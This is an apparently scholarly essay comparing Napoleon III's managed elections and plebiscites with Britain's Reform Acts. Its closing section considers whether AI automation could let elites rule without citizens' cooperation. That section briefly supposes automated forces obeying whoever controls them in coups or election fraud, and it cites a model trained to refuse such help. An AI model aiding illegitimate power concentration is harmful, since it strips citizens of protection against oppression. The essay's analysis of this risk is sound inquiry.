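Before 1848 most French voters had to pay at least 200 francs a year in direct tax. Only 240,983 men were on the register in 1846, in a population of 35.4 million. A revolution overthrew the king in February 1848, and the new Second Republic gave the vote to every man aged 21 or over who had lived for six months in his commune, the smallest unit of local government. By December the register held almost 10 million names, according to *Statistique électorale de la France de 1815 à 1877* (1881). That month voters elected Louis Napoleon President with about three-quarters of the vote.

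In May 1850 the conservative majority in the Assembly passed a law that required three years' residence to vote, instead of six months. A man had to prove his residence from the tax rolls or, if he lived with his parents or his employer, get them to vouch for him. The law mainly excluded workers who moved to find jobs, though it did not mention class. Adolphe Thiers, a leading conservative, called such people the "vile multitude". In Paris the law struck off about 57 per cent of voters, according to *Le bulletin nul* (Huet 2010). *La délimitation de la citoyenneté en Côte-d'Or* (Girollet), which uses local archives, reports that it removed 15 per cent at most in that mostly rural department.

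France probably lost more voters than the 2.8 million Acemoglu and Robinson give, since its electoral registers shrank by 3.2 million names, from 9.94 million to 6.71 million.

Louis Napoleon had approved of this law. But the constitution barred him from a second term, and the Assembly would not change it. In November 1851 he asked the Assembly to restore the old franchise, arguing that this would make the constitution easier to revise. The Assembly refused by 355 votes to 348. On 2 December he dissolved it by force and announced on posters across Paris that universal suffrage was restored.

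Neither change fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well. The model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back, but the French elite did so within about two years. Louis-Napoleon then restored it because he wanted to defeat that rival elite, and the election of 1848 had given him good reason to think that most voters were on his side. In this respect he resembled Disraeli in 1867, except that Disraeli's rivals could still remove him from office afterwards. The Assembly's restriction of the vote also let Louis-Napoleon present an attack on an elected parliament as a defence of the people's rights.

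### Three plebiscites

Louis Napoleon held three plebiscites, in which the whole electorate voted yes or no on a question the government set. The national figures in the table come from Geagea (2022), in *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire*, for 1851 and from Lee for 1852 and 1870. The Paris figures come from Huet.

| Date | What a Yes approved | Yes | No | Yes in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
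| December 1851 | Louis Napoleon staying in power and drawing up a constitution | 7.5 million | 640,000 | 62.2% |
| November 1852 | The return of the Empire | 7,824,000 | 253,000 | 75.5% |
| May 1870 | The Emperor's liberal reforms since 1860 | 7,358,000 | 1,571,000 | 41.3% |

The government chose the date and wording of the plebiscite, and nobody could vote for a different leader or a different constitution. It printed only Yes ballots, so a man who wanted to vote No had to supply his own. In December 1851 Paris was under a state of siege, the prisons were full of people arrested as a precaution, and opposition newspapers could not publish freely. Officials had orders to count a ballot as a Yes if it simply praised Louis Napoleon. Afterwards he said that more than seven million votes had "absolved" him of breaking the law.

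The question in 1870 was harder to answer honestly, because voters had to approve or reject the liberal reforms the Emperor had made since 1860. A man who liked the reforms but wanted a republic could not express both views. Huet studied the spoiled Paris ballots that survive in the archives. Some voters wrote "yes and no", one drew a carrot, and another asked the Emperor what right he had to question him.

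Pressure must have increased the Yes vote, but it cannot explain all of it. Louis Napoleon had won easily in 1848, before he controlled the government. Men could also vote No in large numbers, as nearly 38 per cent of voters in Paris did within three weeks of the coup.

### How officials managed elections

Between plebiscites, voters elected the Legislative Body, the lower house of parliament, every six years. The government treated these elections as votes of confidence in the ruler. Émile Ollivier, a republican who later became the Emperor's chief minister, said that the Emperor was a candidate everywhere "under different names".

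Under the Second Republic, voters in each department had elected several deputies together from a list. In 1852 the government began its preparation for elections by replacing the lists with single-member constituencies, which it drew by decree. It said the change would help voters know their deputies better. Price (2001), in *The management of elections*, points out that the new system also gave more weight to personalities than to programmes, and so favoured well-known local men over parties with a national message.

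The government then chose an official candidate for each seat. It often approached prominent local men, including some who had opposed the regime. The prefect, who ran the department for the central government, toured the area and wrote to the mayors to recommend the candidate. The mayors had reason to listen because the government appointed them and could choose men who had not been elected to the local council. According to Macmillan's *Napoleon III's Second Empire*, officials also told voters that supporting the official candidate would bring roads and tax rebates.

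Martin-Gay's *Aux sources impériales de la démocratie libérale* is the best account of how Napoleon III's government controlled elections. Only the official candidate could print his election address on white paper, which the law reserved for government notices, so his posters looked like announcements from the state. Until 1868, opponents needed permission to start a newspaper or call a public meeting. From 1858, candidates also had to swear loyalty to the Emperor, which kept out republicans who would not take an oath they did not mean.

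A farmer who voted in 1863 would have encountered the government both before polling day and at the polling station. The mayor might have urged him to support the official candidate when handing out the voting cards. On polling day the same mayor ran the polling station, and could leave the room to fetch voters and give them the official candidate's ballot. In 1860 the Legislative Body had ruled that a local official could tell mayors to put out ballots for only one candidate, and to post "intelligent and reliable" people nearby to protect voters from "error and lies".

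The vote was secret by law, but France had no voting booths or ballot envelopes until just before the First World War. A farmer folded his ballot and handed it to the mayor, who could often tell from the feel of the paper which candidate it was for.

These methods worked. Official candidates won all but a handful of seats in 1852, and only five republicans took seats in the 1857 election and the by-elections that followed.

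### What a vote could change in France and Britain

Even an opposition majority could not have governed France. Under the constitution of 1852, only the head of state could propose laws, and he appointed and dismissed ministers as he liked. The legislature had 261 members, down from more than 700 in the Republic's Assembly. They could reject a bill or refuse money, which only left existing policy in place, but they could not amend bills or hold ministers to account. The government chose their presiding officer and wrote their rules, and the head of state could dissolve the legislature. He also appointed the members of the upper house, the Senate, for life.

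Britain had a much smaller electorate than France but a much more powerful elected chamber. The United Kingdom had 1,364,000 registered voters in 1866, when France had about 10 million. That June the Commons brought down the government by amending its reform bill. No vote in the French legislature could have done that in the 1850s or most of the 1860s.

Britain and France differed less in how freely men could vote. British landlords and employers could also watch and punish voters before 1872, and bribery was common. But French prefects and mayors all worked for Napoleon III, while British landlords supported rival parties, so their pressure on voters might help the Liberals in one county and the Conservatives in the next.

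A wide franchise can therefore serve a single ruler if he controls the choice put to voters and their representatives cannot remove him. A dominant state could concentrate power this way without taking the vote from anyone. Britain's wider franchise counts as evidence of shared power mainly because the Commons could bring down governments throughout the period.

### How managed elections gained force

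As President, Napoleon III promised that his opponents would never need to rebel. If the people lost confidence in him, he said in a statement that Price quotes, they had only to put "a negative vote in the ballot box". He tried hard to prevent such a vote, but he could not stop holding elections, because he claimed to rule by the people's vote. His opponents and his own officials could hold him to that claim.

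Some of the first limits came from the Council of State, which judged disputes over local elections. Its members served under the Emperor, but they began to enforce the free and secret vote that his own election decrees of 1852 had promised. In 1856 the Council annulled an election at Veys because the mayor had handed out numbered ballots to see how each man voted. In 1859 it ruled that a voter could not give up his right to secrecy. In 1866 it annulled an election at Vic-sur-Nahon because the mayor and his helpers had swapped the ballots of voters they suspected of opposing them.

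Martin-Gay sees these rulings as a source of modern French election law, but they did less for voters at the time. In June 1868 the Council still held that a prefect was entitled to recommend a candidate to mayors. When officials broke the rules, the Council usually annulled the result only if the margin was small. Martin-Gay notes that this test is weak because a large margin may simply mean that the cheating worked. The Council also had no say over national elections. The Legislative Body judged those itself, and official candidates held most of its seats.

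Voting also became a habit. Under the Republic, men usually had to travel to the main town of their canton to vote, but from 1852 every commune had its own polling station. Geagea quotes the historian Maurice Agulhon, who thought this change helped to educate voters by making elections familiar. Turnout in general elections rose from 63 per cent in 1852 to 73 per cent in 1863 and 78 per cent in 1869, according to *Statistique électorale de la France de 1815 à 1877*. Officials also wanted a high turnout, so the rise alone does not show that voters were growing more independent.

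The republicans changed their tactics as well. Three of the men elected in 1857 refused to swear loyalty to the Emperor and so could not sit. Ollivier and four others took the oath, hoping to change the regime from inside. From 1860 the Emperor gradually relaxed his control. In 1865 his government said it would in future pick mayors from the elected councillors. Two laws of 1868 let people start newspapers without permission and hold public meetings after giving notice. The law on meetings excluded politics, but a speaker debating a social question could easily bring it in.

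The opposition made large gains in the general election of 1869, the first after these laws. The Spectator thought voters had sent the new deputies to end or limit the Emperor's personal power. At the start of 1870 Ollivier became head of a new ministry, less than thirteen years after voters first elected him as an opponent of the regime. The Emperor had begun these changes when he faced only five republican deputies, and elections did not force all of them on him. But the 1869 result made them much harder to reverse.

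Napoleon III asked the country to approve this more liberal Empire in a plebiscite in May 1870. A few days later, The Spectator argued that the plebiscite had damaged parliamentary government. The new constitution let the Emperor appeal to the people whenever he chose, so the deputies would always know that he could bypass them. The Spectator thought the millions of Yes votes had cancelled the instructions that the same electorate had given the deputies a year before.

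The Spectator also doubted that the majority meant much. The great towns had voted No, and so had about a fifth of the army, voting in barracks in front of their officers. It exaggerated in claiming that Paris had rejected the Emperor by more than two to one; Huet puts the No vote there at 58.7 per cent. But it was right that his opponents were concentrated where they could do the most harm, while many of his supporters would have voted for any government in power.

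France went to war with Prussia in July 1870, lost the battle of Sedan at the beginning of September, and became a republic two days later. Because military defeat ended the regime, nobody can know whether the deputies would have won control over ministers. The republicans who took over had spent years attacking the Emperor's elections, but when they called a vote for a National Assembly in February 1871, they kept the rules on who could vote from his decree of 1852.

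## Whether supremacy itself helped or hindered reform

No British government of the period faced a danger comparable to the Prussian army, which brought down Napoleon III within two months of the outbreak of war. Britain's value as a counterexample to the claim that dominant states turn oligarchic depends on how this security affected politics at home. If it had no effect, the Reform Acts are evidence about nineteenth-century states in general but provide little evidence about dominant ones.

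### How far ahead Britain was

Britain's industrial lead over its rivals grew between the first and second Reform Acts and had begun to shrink by the third. The table combines estimates of industrial output per head from Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which calls them "far from perfect", with shares of world manufacturing from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

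| | Output per head, 1830 (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 1860 | 1880 | Share of world manufacturing, 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 25 | 64 | 87 | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 14 | 21 | 38 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| France | 12 | 20 | 28 | 4.2% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Germany | 9 | 15 | 25 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |

Even in 1860 Britain made only a fifth of the world's manufactures, about the same as China, which had a far larger population. Britain's lead over the other Western powers was much greater, but they were catching up by the 1880s. According to figures from Fordham University, Britain mined about fifteen times as much coal as Germany in the early 1820s, but less than two and a half times as much by the early 1880s.

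Britain had 644,388 tons of fighting ships in 1880 and Germany had 145,500, according to Hansard. France was the more serious rival. In 1860 it had 49 steam-powered ships of the line, the largest class of wooden warship, and Britain had 58, according to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*. New technology could also make an existing fleet less valuable. *The Great Race*, a study of naval innovation, describes the Royal Navy's concern at reports that France was building a large steam warship cased in iron. Crisher and Souva, in *Power at Sea*, warn that total tonnage does not show how well a fleet would fight.

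Some Britons doubted their country's supremacy in 1884, the year of the third Reform Act. In *What is the Truth about the Navy?*, published that September, the journalist W. T. Stead asked whether the fleet was still clearly superior to its rivals. The Spectator summarised his newspaper's findings as showing that Britain could beat any single power but was not safe against "even moderate combinations". By December The Spectator was calling for a calmer tone.

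Britain was never supreme on land. It had a small army, and it fought Russia alongside France in the Crimean War of 1853–56. Macmillan's *Taking Measure* includes one general index of power that puts Britain level with Russia for 1816–1830. British supremacy therefore meant naval strength and an industrial lead, which made invasion unlikely but did not let Britain dictate to the Continent.

### Whether security allowed more liberty

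Sir John Seeley, a Cambridge historian, argued in lectures in 1885 that a state under less pressure from abroad can allow more liberty at home. Dobreva (2006) sets out the reasoning in *"Second Image Reversed" Reexamined*. A country with exposed borders needs universal military service, which requires a government that can command its people, while an island does not need such a government. The German historian Otto Hintze added that armies strengthen conservative rulers, while navies tend to go with commerce and liberal politics. Political scientists call the combined argument the Seeley-Hintze law.

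Prussia is their main example of the opposite case. Its army helped restore the monarchy after the revolution of 1848. In the early 1860s its parliament refused to fund an army reform, so Otto von Bismarck, the chief minister, governed without an approved budget. When the reformed army defeated Austria in 1866, conservatives gained at the polls and most Prussian liberals accepted a compromise. Parliament then lost its annual control over military spending. Prussia had built a powerful army because it was in danger, but politicians stopped resisting the army's commanders because it had won, which is one way success abroad could concentrate power at home.

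If security helped reform in Britain, bills should have passed in calm years and failed in dangerous ones.

| Date | Situation abroad | Reform bills |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–32 | Peace, after a revolution in France | Passed at the third attempt |
| 1852 | Alarm about France | Failed |
| 1854 | War with Russia | Dropped |
| 1859–60 | Alarm about French ironclads | Two failed |
| 1866–67 | No major naval scare | One failed, one passed |
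| 1884 | Naval scare from September | Passed |

This pattern supports Seeley less than it first appears to, because danger abroad clearly stopped a bill only in 1854. Saunders blames the other failures of the 1850s on MPs' disagreement about how far reform should go, and the 1866 bill failed without a naval scare. The 1884 scare is weak evidence against Seeley, because it began after the Commons had passed the bill.

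Seeley's argument also concerns how tightly a government controls its people, which is separate from how many of them vote. Germany, his example of a state under pressure, let all men over 25 vote for its parliament after 1870, when Britain still excluded most men. His argument explains who had the vote less well than it explains why the British parliament could dismiss ministers and the German one could not.

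Dobreva doubts even that, using Spain as a test. Spain has long coasts on two seas, so the law seems to predict a liberal state like Britain. Instead its generals repeatedly intervened in politics, and from 1876 the king and his ministers arranged for two parties to alternate in office, with the interior minister managing the elections. Dobreva suggests the real cause may be the political strength of landowners, since they were also powerful in Prussia.

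Neither part of this objection is decisive. Spain has a land border with France, whose armies had invaded it twice since 1800, so it was never as secure as Britain. British landowners were also politically strong: they still held more than half of cabinet posts in the years when Parliament passed the third Act. But Spain does show that a coastline is not enough to produce a liberal state.

### Whether danger forces rulers to bargain

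The opposite theory holds that rulers share power because they need help against foreign enemies. In early modern Europe, a king might face attack from several directions and need money quickly. The nobles and merchants who had the money could demand a say in government and threaten to move to a neighbouring state if he refused. Chinese emperors were in a stronger position because their large, unified country was harder to leave. On this view, supremacy endangers liberty because it frees rulers from the need to bargain.

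For Britain, the theory predicts that reform would come during or soon after major wars and stall when the country was safe. The three Acts do not fit, because the first came seventeen years after the wars against Napoleon ended and none came during a major war. The 1918 Act fits much better, but by then Britain had lost its industrial lead to the United States.

Evidence from other countries gives the theory limited support. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2011), Aidt and Jensen studied twelve western European states between 1820 and 1938. In their main estimates, being in a non-colonial war was associated with an immediate increase of about four percentage points in the share of potential voters who could vote. But war did not reliably predict when countries passed major reforms.

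The theory fits the period before British supremacy better. According to the New York Review of Books, the historian John Brewer challenged the old view that eighteenth-century England had a small, weak state. He argued that England was unusually good at raising money for war, partly because taxpayers accepted taxes that Parliament had approved. Parliament had therefore secured its control of money while the Crown badly needed funds to fight France.

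If Brewer is right, earlier dangers had helped give Britain a strong parliament before it became dominant. Its later reforms would then be a poor guide to a state that became dominant without first having to bargain with its people.

### Whether a dominant elite gains by sharing the vote

Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, argue that supremacy gives an elite a reason to widen the franchise. In their model, countries compete for territory by spending on arms. Each country funds its arms with a flat income tax, and all its citizens benefit equally from its territory. A poor voter pays less than a rich one for the same warship, so poor voters want more warships than rich voters do.

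A rich elite in the leading country can deter rival countries by giving poorer people control of the budget. Rivals may doubt the elite's own promise to pay for a larger fleet, but they can expect one if poorer people control the spending, and they then do best to spend less themselves.

Vesperoni and Wärneryd give an example with three countries. The outcome depends on the income of each country's middle voter, adjusted for how cheaply the country can turn money into military strength. At first this figure is 0.4 in the leading country and 0.5 in the other two, and the leader holds about 43 per cent of the territory. When each elite then chooses how far to extend the vote, the leader's figure falls to about 0.17 and its rivals' to about 0.48. The leader's military strength roughly doubles, each rival's falls by about a third, and the leader's share of the territory rises to about 70 per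 cent.

Vesperoni and Wärneryd point out that Britain's three Acts coincided with the growth of its empire. They also quote an 1872 speech in which Disraeli said that the working classes were proud of belonging to "an Imperial country". But he gave that speech five years after his Act, and his letters from 1867 are about beating Gladstone. The model predicts that the new voters would demand more ships, but governments economised on the navy for most of the period between the second and third Acts.

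The United States is a further difficulty. Vesperoni and Wärneryd count it among the leading powers of the late nineteenth century, when nearly all its white men could vote. Yet in 1890, according to Hansard, its fleet was about a ninth the size of Britain's and smaller than Germany's, so a wide franchise had evidently not led to heavy spending on warships.

### States that widened the vote without supremacy

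Weaker states also widened the vote, and some went further sooner, which is the strongest reason to doubt that supremacy caused reform. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, and Germany had it from unification in 1871. Most American states had dropped their property tests for white men by the 1860s, and the United States formally ended racial limits on the vote in 1870. Sweden, a minor power, passed its main reforms in 1866 and 1909, and Aidt and Jensen cite a historian who thinks the threat of revolution was central to both.

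A country also did not need supremacy to have a government that answered to parliament. Belgium was small and lay between France and Germany, but its ministers were accountable to its parliament. Like Britain, it also had a fairly narrow franchise, which lasted until 1893. Denmark had a wide franchise, but from 1870 to 1901 a small group of landowners controlled the government against the wishes of most members of parliament.

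Supremacy may even have delayed reform. Aidt and Jensen find that European reforms cluster in 1848–50 and 1918–19, when revolutions abroad alarmed ruling elites. In their estimates, one more revolution elsewhere in Europe roughly doubled the odds that a country would pass a major reform that year. The Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland widened the vote in 1848 and Denmark in 1849, but Britain, the richest and most secure of these countries, rejected the Chartists' petition.

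Supremacy is only one possible reason for that refusal. Parliament had already given much of the middle class the vote in 1832 and could rely on them as special constables. The British elite also had more to lose from a wide franchise than the German elite did, because the Commons, unlike the German parliament, could bring down governments.

Foreign ideas also reached Britain despite its supremacy. English newspapers were reporting the Paris revolution of July 1830 by 3 August, and the news encouraged new MPs to support reform.

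The comparison suggests that states did not need supremacy to adopt a wide franchise, and that supremacy was not enough by itself to prevent one. It cannot show whether supremacy had a smaller effect, because Britain was the only state of the period with this kind of lead, and it was also an island with an old parliament and early industry. British power had its clearest effect in Jamaica, where it helped the planters avoid sharing political power.

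### What kind of case Britain is

Britain was an oligarchy extending the vote, whereas the usual worry about dominant states is that an established democracy will become an oligarchy. While most British men had no vote, a party could hope to gain by enfranchising some of them, as Disraeli did. Once every adult can vote, few people are left to enfranchise, and a party that wants to change the electorate may gain more by excluding its opponents' supporters.

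Vesperoni and Wärneryd note that Britain and the United States remained democracies between the world wars, while Germany, Italy and Japan did not. This comparison is more relevant to an established democracy than the Reform Acts are, but Britain was by then no longer the leading industrial power, and the countries that lost their democracies had many other troubles.

Britain's lead also came from industries that needed more and more workers. By 1840 barely a quarter of its labour force was in agriculture, according to an article on Brewminate, a history site. The share was still about twice as high in France and Germany thirty years later. British coal output grew ninefold between the early 1820s and the early 1880s, and most of it had to be cut by hand. The navy depended on civilian labour as well, since it could recruit from the large merchant fleet in wartime.

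The growth that put Britain ahead also gathered workers in towns and mines, where they could organise and strike. A country that gained a similar lead through automation might need fewer workers as it grew stronger, so its people could lose leverage.

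## Whether these causes would work if rulers did not need citizens

Nineteenth-century British governments needed the cooperation of many people to raise taxes, crew the navy and guard London. Artificial intelligence (AI) might let a future government do all of this with machines, and several writers expect democracy to weaken if that happens. Whether they are right depends partly on why Parliament passed the Reform Acts, because only some of the explanations rely on people having leverage over the government.

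### The argument from automation

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracy spread, gives the fullest version of the argument. It concludes that elites shared power mainly because they gained from doing so. They needed soldiers, taxpayers and, as industry advanced, educated workers. If machines can fight and produce wealth, elites will gain little from sharing the vote, and poorer voters may still tax them. AI would also make it cheaper to watch people and stop a revolt before it starts. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, but AI might be able to, which would remove an old weakness of dictatorships.

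Governments could become less responsive to citizens without anyone seizing power. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, takes up this argument, which Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". Governments respond to people today because people drive economic growth, the argument goes, and if AI outcompetes people at nearly every job, governments will have less and less reason to respond.

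One reply is that people would still own the machines. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages would disappear but points out that the income from AI would go to the owners of capital. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Davidson therefore doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control, as long as AI systems do what their owners want.

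This is a good answer to the fear that machines will end up in charge, but not to the fear of oligarchy. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, and Davidson agrees that power could pass to a few owners, executives and officials.

Davidson also argues that a slow decline would give people time to understand the problem and respond. But their means of responding would shrink during that time. Irish freeholders frightened the British government in 1828 and lost their votes in 1829, once ministers had calmed the country by other means.

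### Evidence from oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy with countries whose governments get most of their income from oil or minerals rather than from their people's work. Such a government has little reason to build schools, because it does not need a skilled population to tax. It needs only enough workers to extract and ship the oil. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still takes some labour to extract, whereas AI will keep improving and could also replace officials and soldiers.

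These countries' records are more mixed than the comparison suggests. *Position* lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog that show otherwise. Child deaths there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person, but its infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in such states set policy according to the threats they see to their own survival.

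Omanis got clinics but no control over their government, which the same sultan headed throughout those years. A state that does not need its people's taxes may still look after them, so good public services would not show that people had kept any power.

Norway is a more hopeful case because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. Since the worry about AI mostly concerns established democracies, this evidence counts against the pessimistic view.

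Norway's example does not count for much, however. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, so the state still depends on its people for much of the rest. It also needs them as officials, police and soldiers. No oil state has been able to replace those people with machines, so none is a test of what would happen if a government could.

### How much governments still need people

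The sources of government revenue are one measure of this dependence. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Drago and Laine. Oil provides about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure the typical rich state still drew most of its revenue from its people's earnings and spending. The OECD figure predates much of the recent progress in AI, but in late 2026 every government still relies on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so the argument from automation is a forecast.

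Von Knebel notes that AI development was still short of skilled people and that drones were unlikely to replace soldiers entirely in the near term. The studies behind both points date from 2010 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to the present. The paper's more lasting point is that a country can need a few highly trained people without needing an educated population.

Being needed by rulers has never by itself protected people very well. For most of recorded history, rulers depended on peasants' labour and gave hardly any of them a vote. Jamaica's planters needed freed people to work their estates, but abolished their own assembly rather than let freed people win control of it. British workers had more leverage than either group because they lived close together in towns, where they could strike and demonstrate in large numbers.

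Automation could therefore take away most people's leverage long before it made human work worthless. A government might still need engineers and the owners of data centres, and would try to satisfy them. The writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian* thought the government was trying to satisfy the middle class in much the same way in 1831.

### Revolt when people are poorer and force is cheaper

The threat-of-revolution theory depends most directly on citizens' leverage over rulers. In the invented society used earlier, each poor person has an income of 1.0 and would get 1.1 from a revolt that left 44 per cent of the country's wealth intact. If that surviving share, μ, fell below 40 per cent, each would get less than 1.0 from a revolt, so the elite would concede neither money nor votes.

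Automated weapons and surveillance could have the same effect by making revolts more likely to fail. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds. If revolts can fail, and a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing, halving the chance of success is equivalent to halving μ.

But automation would also make many people poorer, and poor people have more reason to revolt when they have less to lose. Suppose automation cuts each poor person's income from 1.0 to 0.25 while the country's average income stays at 2. Each rich person's income then rises from 6 to 9. The table otherwise uses the same assumptions, including the 20 per cent ceiling on taxes.

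| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income of each poor person | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Income of each rich person | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| The elite concedes nothing if μ is below | 40% | 10% |
| Even the vote cannot prevent a revolt if μ is above | 48% | 24% |
| Cost of democracy to each rich person, per period | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Before automation, a revolt that would leave 44 per cent of wealth intact is worth attempting only if it has at least a 91 per cent chance of success. After automation, a 23 per cent chance is enough. In this model, automation therefore ends concessions only if it strengthens the government faster than it impoverishes the people. It could also lead to a revolution that no concession can prevent, because taxes have a ceiling and the vote no longer gives the poor as much as they could seize.

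The form of the elite's wealth matters too, because rebels would find skills harder to seize than other assets, as Acemoglu and Robinson remark. Rebels could therefore take more from a rich class that owned robots and data centres than from one made up of lawyers and doctors, unless the owners could disable the machines or move them abroad. Von Knebel adds that owners who cannot move their wealth have more to fear from voters, since they cannot escape a tax by leaving.

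The elite would therefore have more reason to pay for force, and force would probably cost less. In 1848 the government needed middle-class volunteers to help guard London against the Chartists. A government with automated police could keep order without the loyalty of any class.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. However, gun ownership is a poor measure of people's leverage over rulers. British reformers relied much more on crowds, petitions and the threat to withhold taxes. Von Knebel also cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will spread beyond governments within two decades. This could help rebels, which would give rulers a reason to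 appease people again, but it would also arm dangerous groups.

### Public goods and a smaller elite

Lizzeri and Persico's explanation seems more likely to hold when rulers don't need citizens, because in their model the elite extends the vote even if people outside the elite have no power over it. The model requires parties that compete for votes and a public good that the elite values more than a share of the money.

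In their example, where half the population belongs to the elite, the case for reform disappears if the public good is worth less than 2 to each person. In an automated economy, the rich would still find it hard to buy protection from epidemics privately, but other public goods might lose their value to them. Employers who no longer needed skilled workers, for instance, would gain little from public schools.

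A shrinking elite would be a bigger problem. The same arithmetic shows how valuable the public good must be for elites of different sizes.

| Elite's share of the population | Value of the public good at which the elite gains from a wider vote |
|---|---|
| 50% | Between 2 and 4 |
| 10% | Between 10 and 20 |
| 1% | Between 100 and 200 |

The public good has to be worth more when the elite is smaller, because fewer people share the money and each member gives up more when the government spends it on everyone. (Above the top of each range, parties offer the public good even without new voters.) If automation concentrated power in a tenth of the population, a sewer system worth 3 to each person would not give that elite a reason to share the vote, though it would have been enough for an elite made up of half the population.

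Lizzeri and Persico mention a finding that women in the United States got the vote earlier in states where they were a smaller share of the population. This fits the same reasoning, because it suggests that voters are more willing to share power with a small group than with a large one. The millions of people put out of work by automation would be a very large group.

### Rivalry, belief and exchange

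Party rivalry does not depend on what voters produce. Disraeli extended the vote because he wanted to beat Gladstone, and the new voters' usefulness to the economy had little influence on his decision. A party that needs votes to win office has an incentive to court people who do no paid work, as parties now court pensioners. This is probably the strongest reason to think a highly automated country could remain democratic.

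Political rivalry protects voters only while defeated leaders leave office. Russell's ministers resigned in 1866 after losing a vote in the Commons, whereas Louis Napoleon sent soldiers to close an Assembly that opposed him. A leader who wants to stay in office after losing needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. If machines did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a defeated leader would have less reason to leave.

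Politicians who believe in a wider vote can also extend it to people who have no leverage over them, but the effect of belief on its own is the hardest to measure. Perhaps the closest thing to a test is the 1867 vote on Mill's proposal to enfranchise women, which had no threat or obvious party advantage behind it. Just over a quarter of the MPs who voted supported it. If that is a fair guide, belief alone would have persuaded only a minority of Victorian politicians to share power. Modern politicians, however, have grown up with universal suffrage and may feel more strongly about it.

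Automation might also undermine some of the beliefs that helped bring about reform. Gladstone praised working men for their thrift and self-control, and Will Thorne argued in 1916 that men fit to fight were fit to vote. Both treated the vote as something people earned, and it would be harder to argue that people had earned it if they had never had a job or served in an army. Mill's argument would hold up better, because he thought MPs misunderstood people whose lives they did not share. They could misunderstand the unemployed as easily as they misunderstood strikers.

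The exchange theory has the bleakest implication, which is that rulers who need neither taxes nor soldiers from their people have no reason to offer them votes in return. Von Knebel thinks automated warfare would remove the need to grant the vote in exchange for conscription, though people whose taxes still funded wars might keep some influence.

But rulers have not always withdrawn the vote when their original reason for granting it disappeared. Armies have shrunk since about 1970, and many Western countries have ended conscription while keeping universal suffrage. These governments still needed their people as workers and taxpayers, so the example shows only that democracy can survive when governments depend less on citizens as soldiers.

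*Position* proposes a "token tax" on AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could replace revenue that governments now get from wages, but it would not restore citizens' leverage, because the money would come from AI rather than their work. A later government could also repeal the tax or keep the proceeds for its supporters, so the proposal has the same commitment problem as the payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

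### Taking away a vote that people already have

An elite can refuse reform by doing nothing, but to take back the vote it has to act against people who can still use it. This is the main reason for caution in drawing lessons from the Reform Acts for modern democracies. The reasons Parliament granted votes may be a poor guide to what would stop a government from withdrawing them.

Acemoglu and Robinson's original model assumes that the vote cannot be withdrawn once it is granted. Their 1999 paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, drops that assumption. In the new model, the elite may mount a coup because democracy redistributes their wealth, and very unequal countries may swing between democracy and dictatorship.

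In the invented society, automation could make a coup more tempting to the rich. Before automation, democracy costs each rich person 0.8 per period for ever, a present value of about 8. Afterwards it costs 1.4 per period, a present value of about 14. If a coup would end democracy for good, each rich person would be willing to pay up to about 14 for one after automation. Automated forces might also make a coup cheaper.

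A majority of voters could also have reason to exclude the rest. Suppose everyone in Lizzeri and Persico's example can vote, and 60 per cent could disfranchise the other 40 per cent. If the public good is worth more than 2, everyone gets it under universal suffrage, and the majority would lose by disfranchising the minority. If it is worth less than 2, parties compete by handing out money, and excluding the minority raises the majority's average share from 1 to about 1.7. Public goods that people value may therefore help protect an existing franchise, as well as give elites a reason to widen a narrow one.

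Courts are the most obvious protection, but they depend on other people obeying them. No British court could have stopped Parliament from disfranchising the Irish freeholders in 1829. A written constitution would make such a law harder to pass, but judges still need officials and police to enforce their rulings. Napoleon III's Council of State annulled several dishonest local elections, and its rulings took effect because his own government accepted them.

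Officials and soldiers can refuse to cooperate, as some railway workers did in 1848 after their employer swore them in as special constables. A government that needs thousands of people to arrest voters or falsify results has to worry about such refusals. Automation would reduce the number of people it had to persuade.

The AI company Anthropic has tried to give its AI model, Claude, a similar disposition to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values it wants Claude to have. According to a passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters".

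If the training works, this protection would not require citizens to have any leverage, but it would depend on Anthropic, which could rewrite the document, and on governments being unable to get a more obedient system elsewhere. A law requiring all military and police systems to refuse such orders would cover more systems, but the government would have to enforce it against itself.

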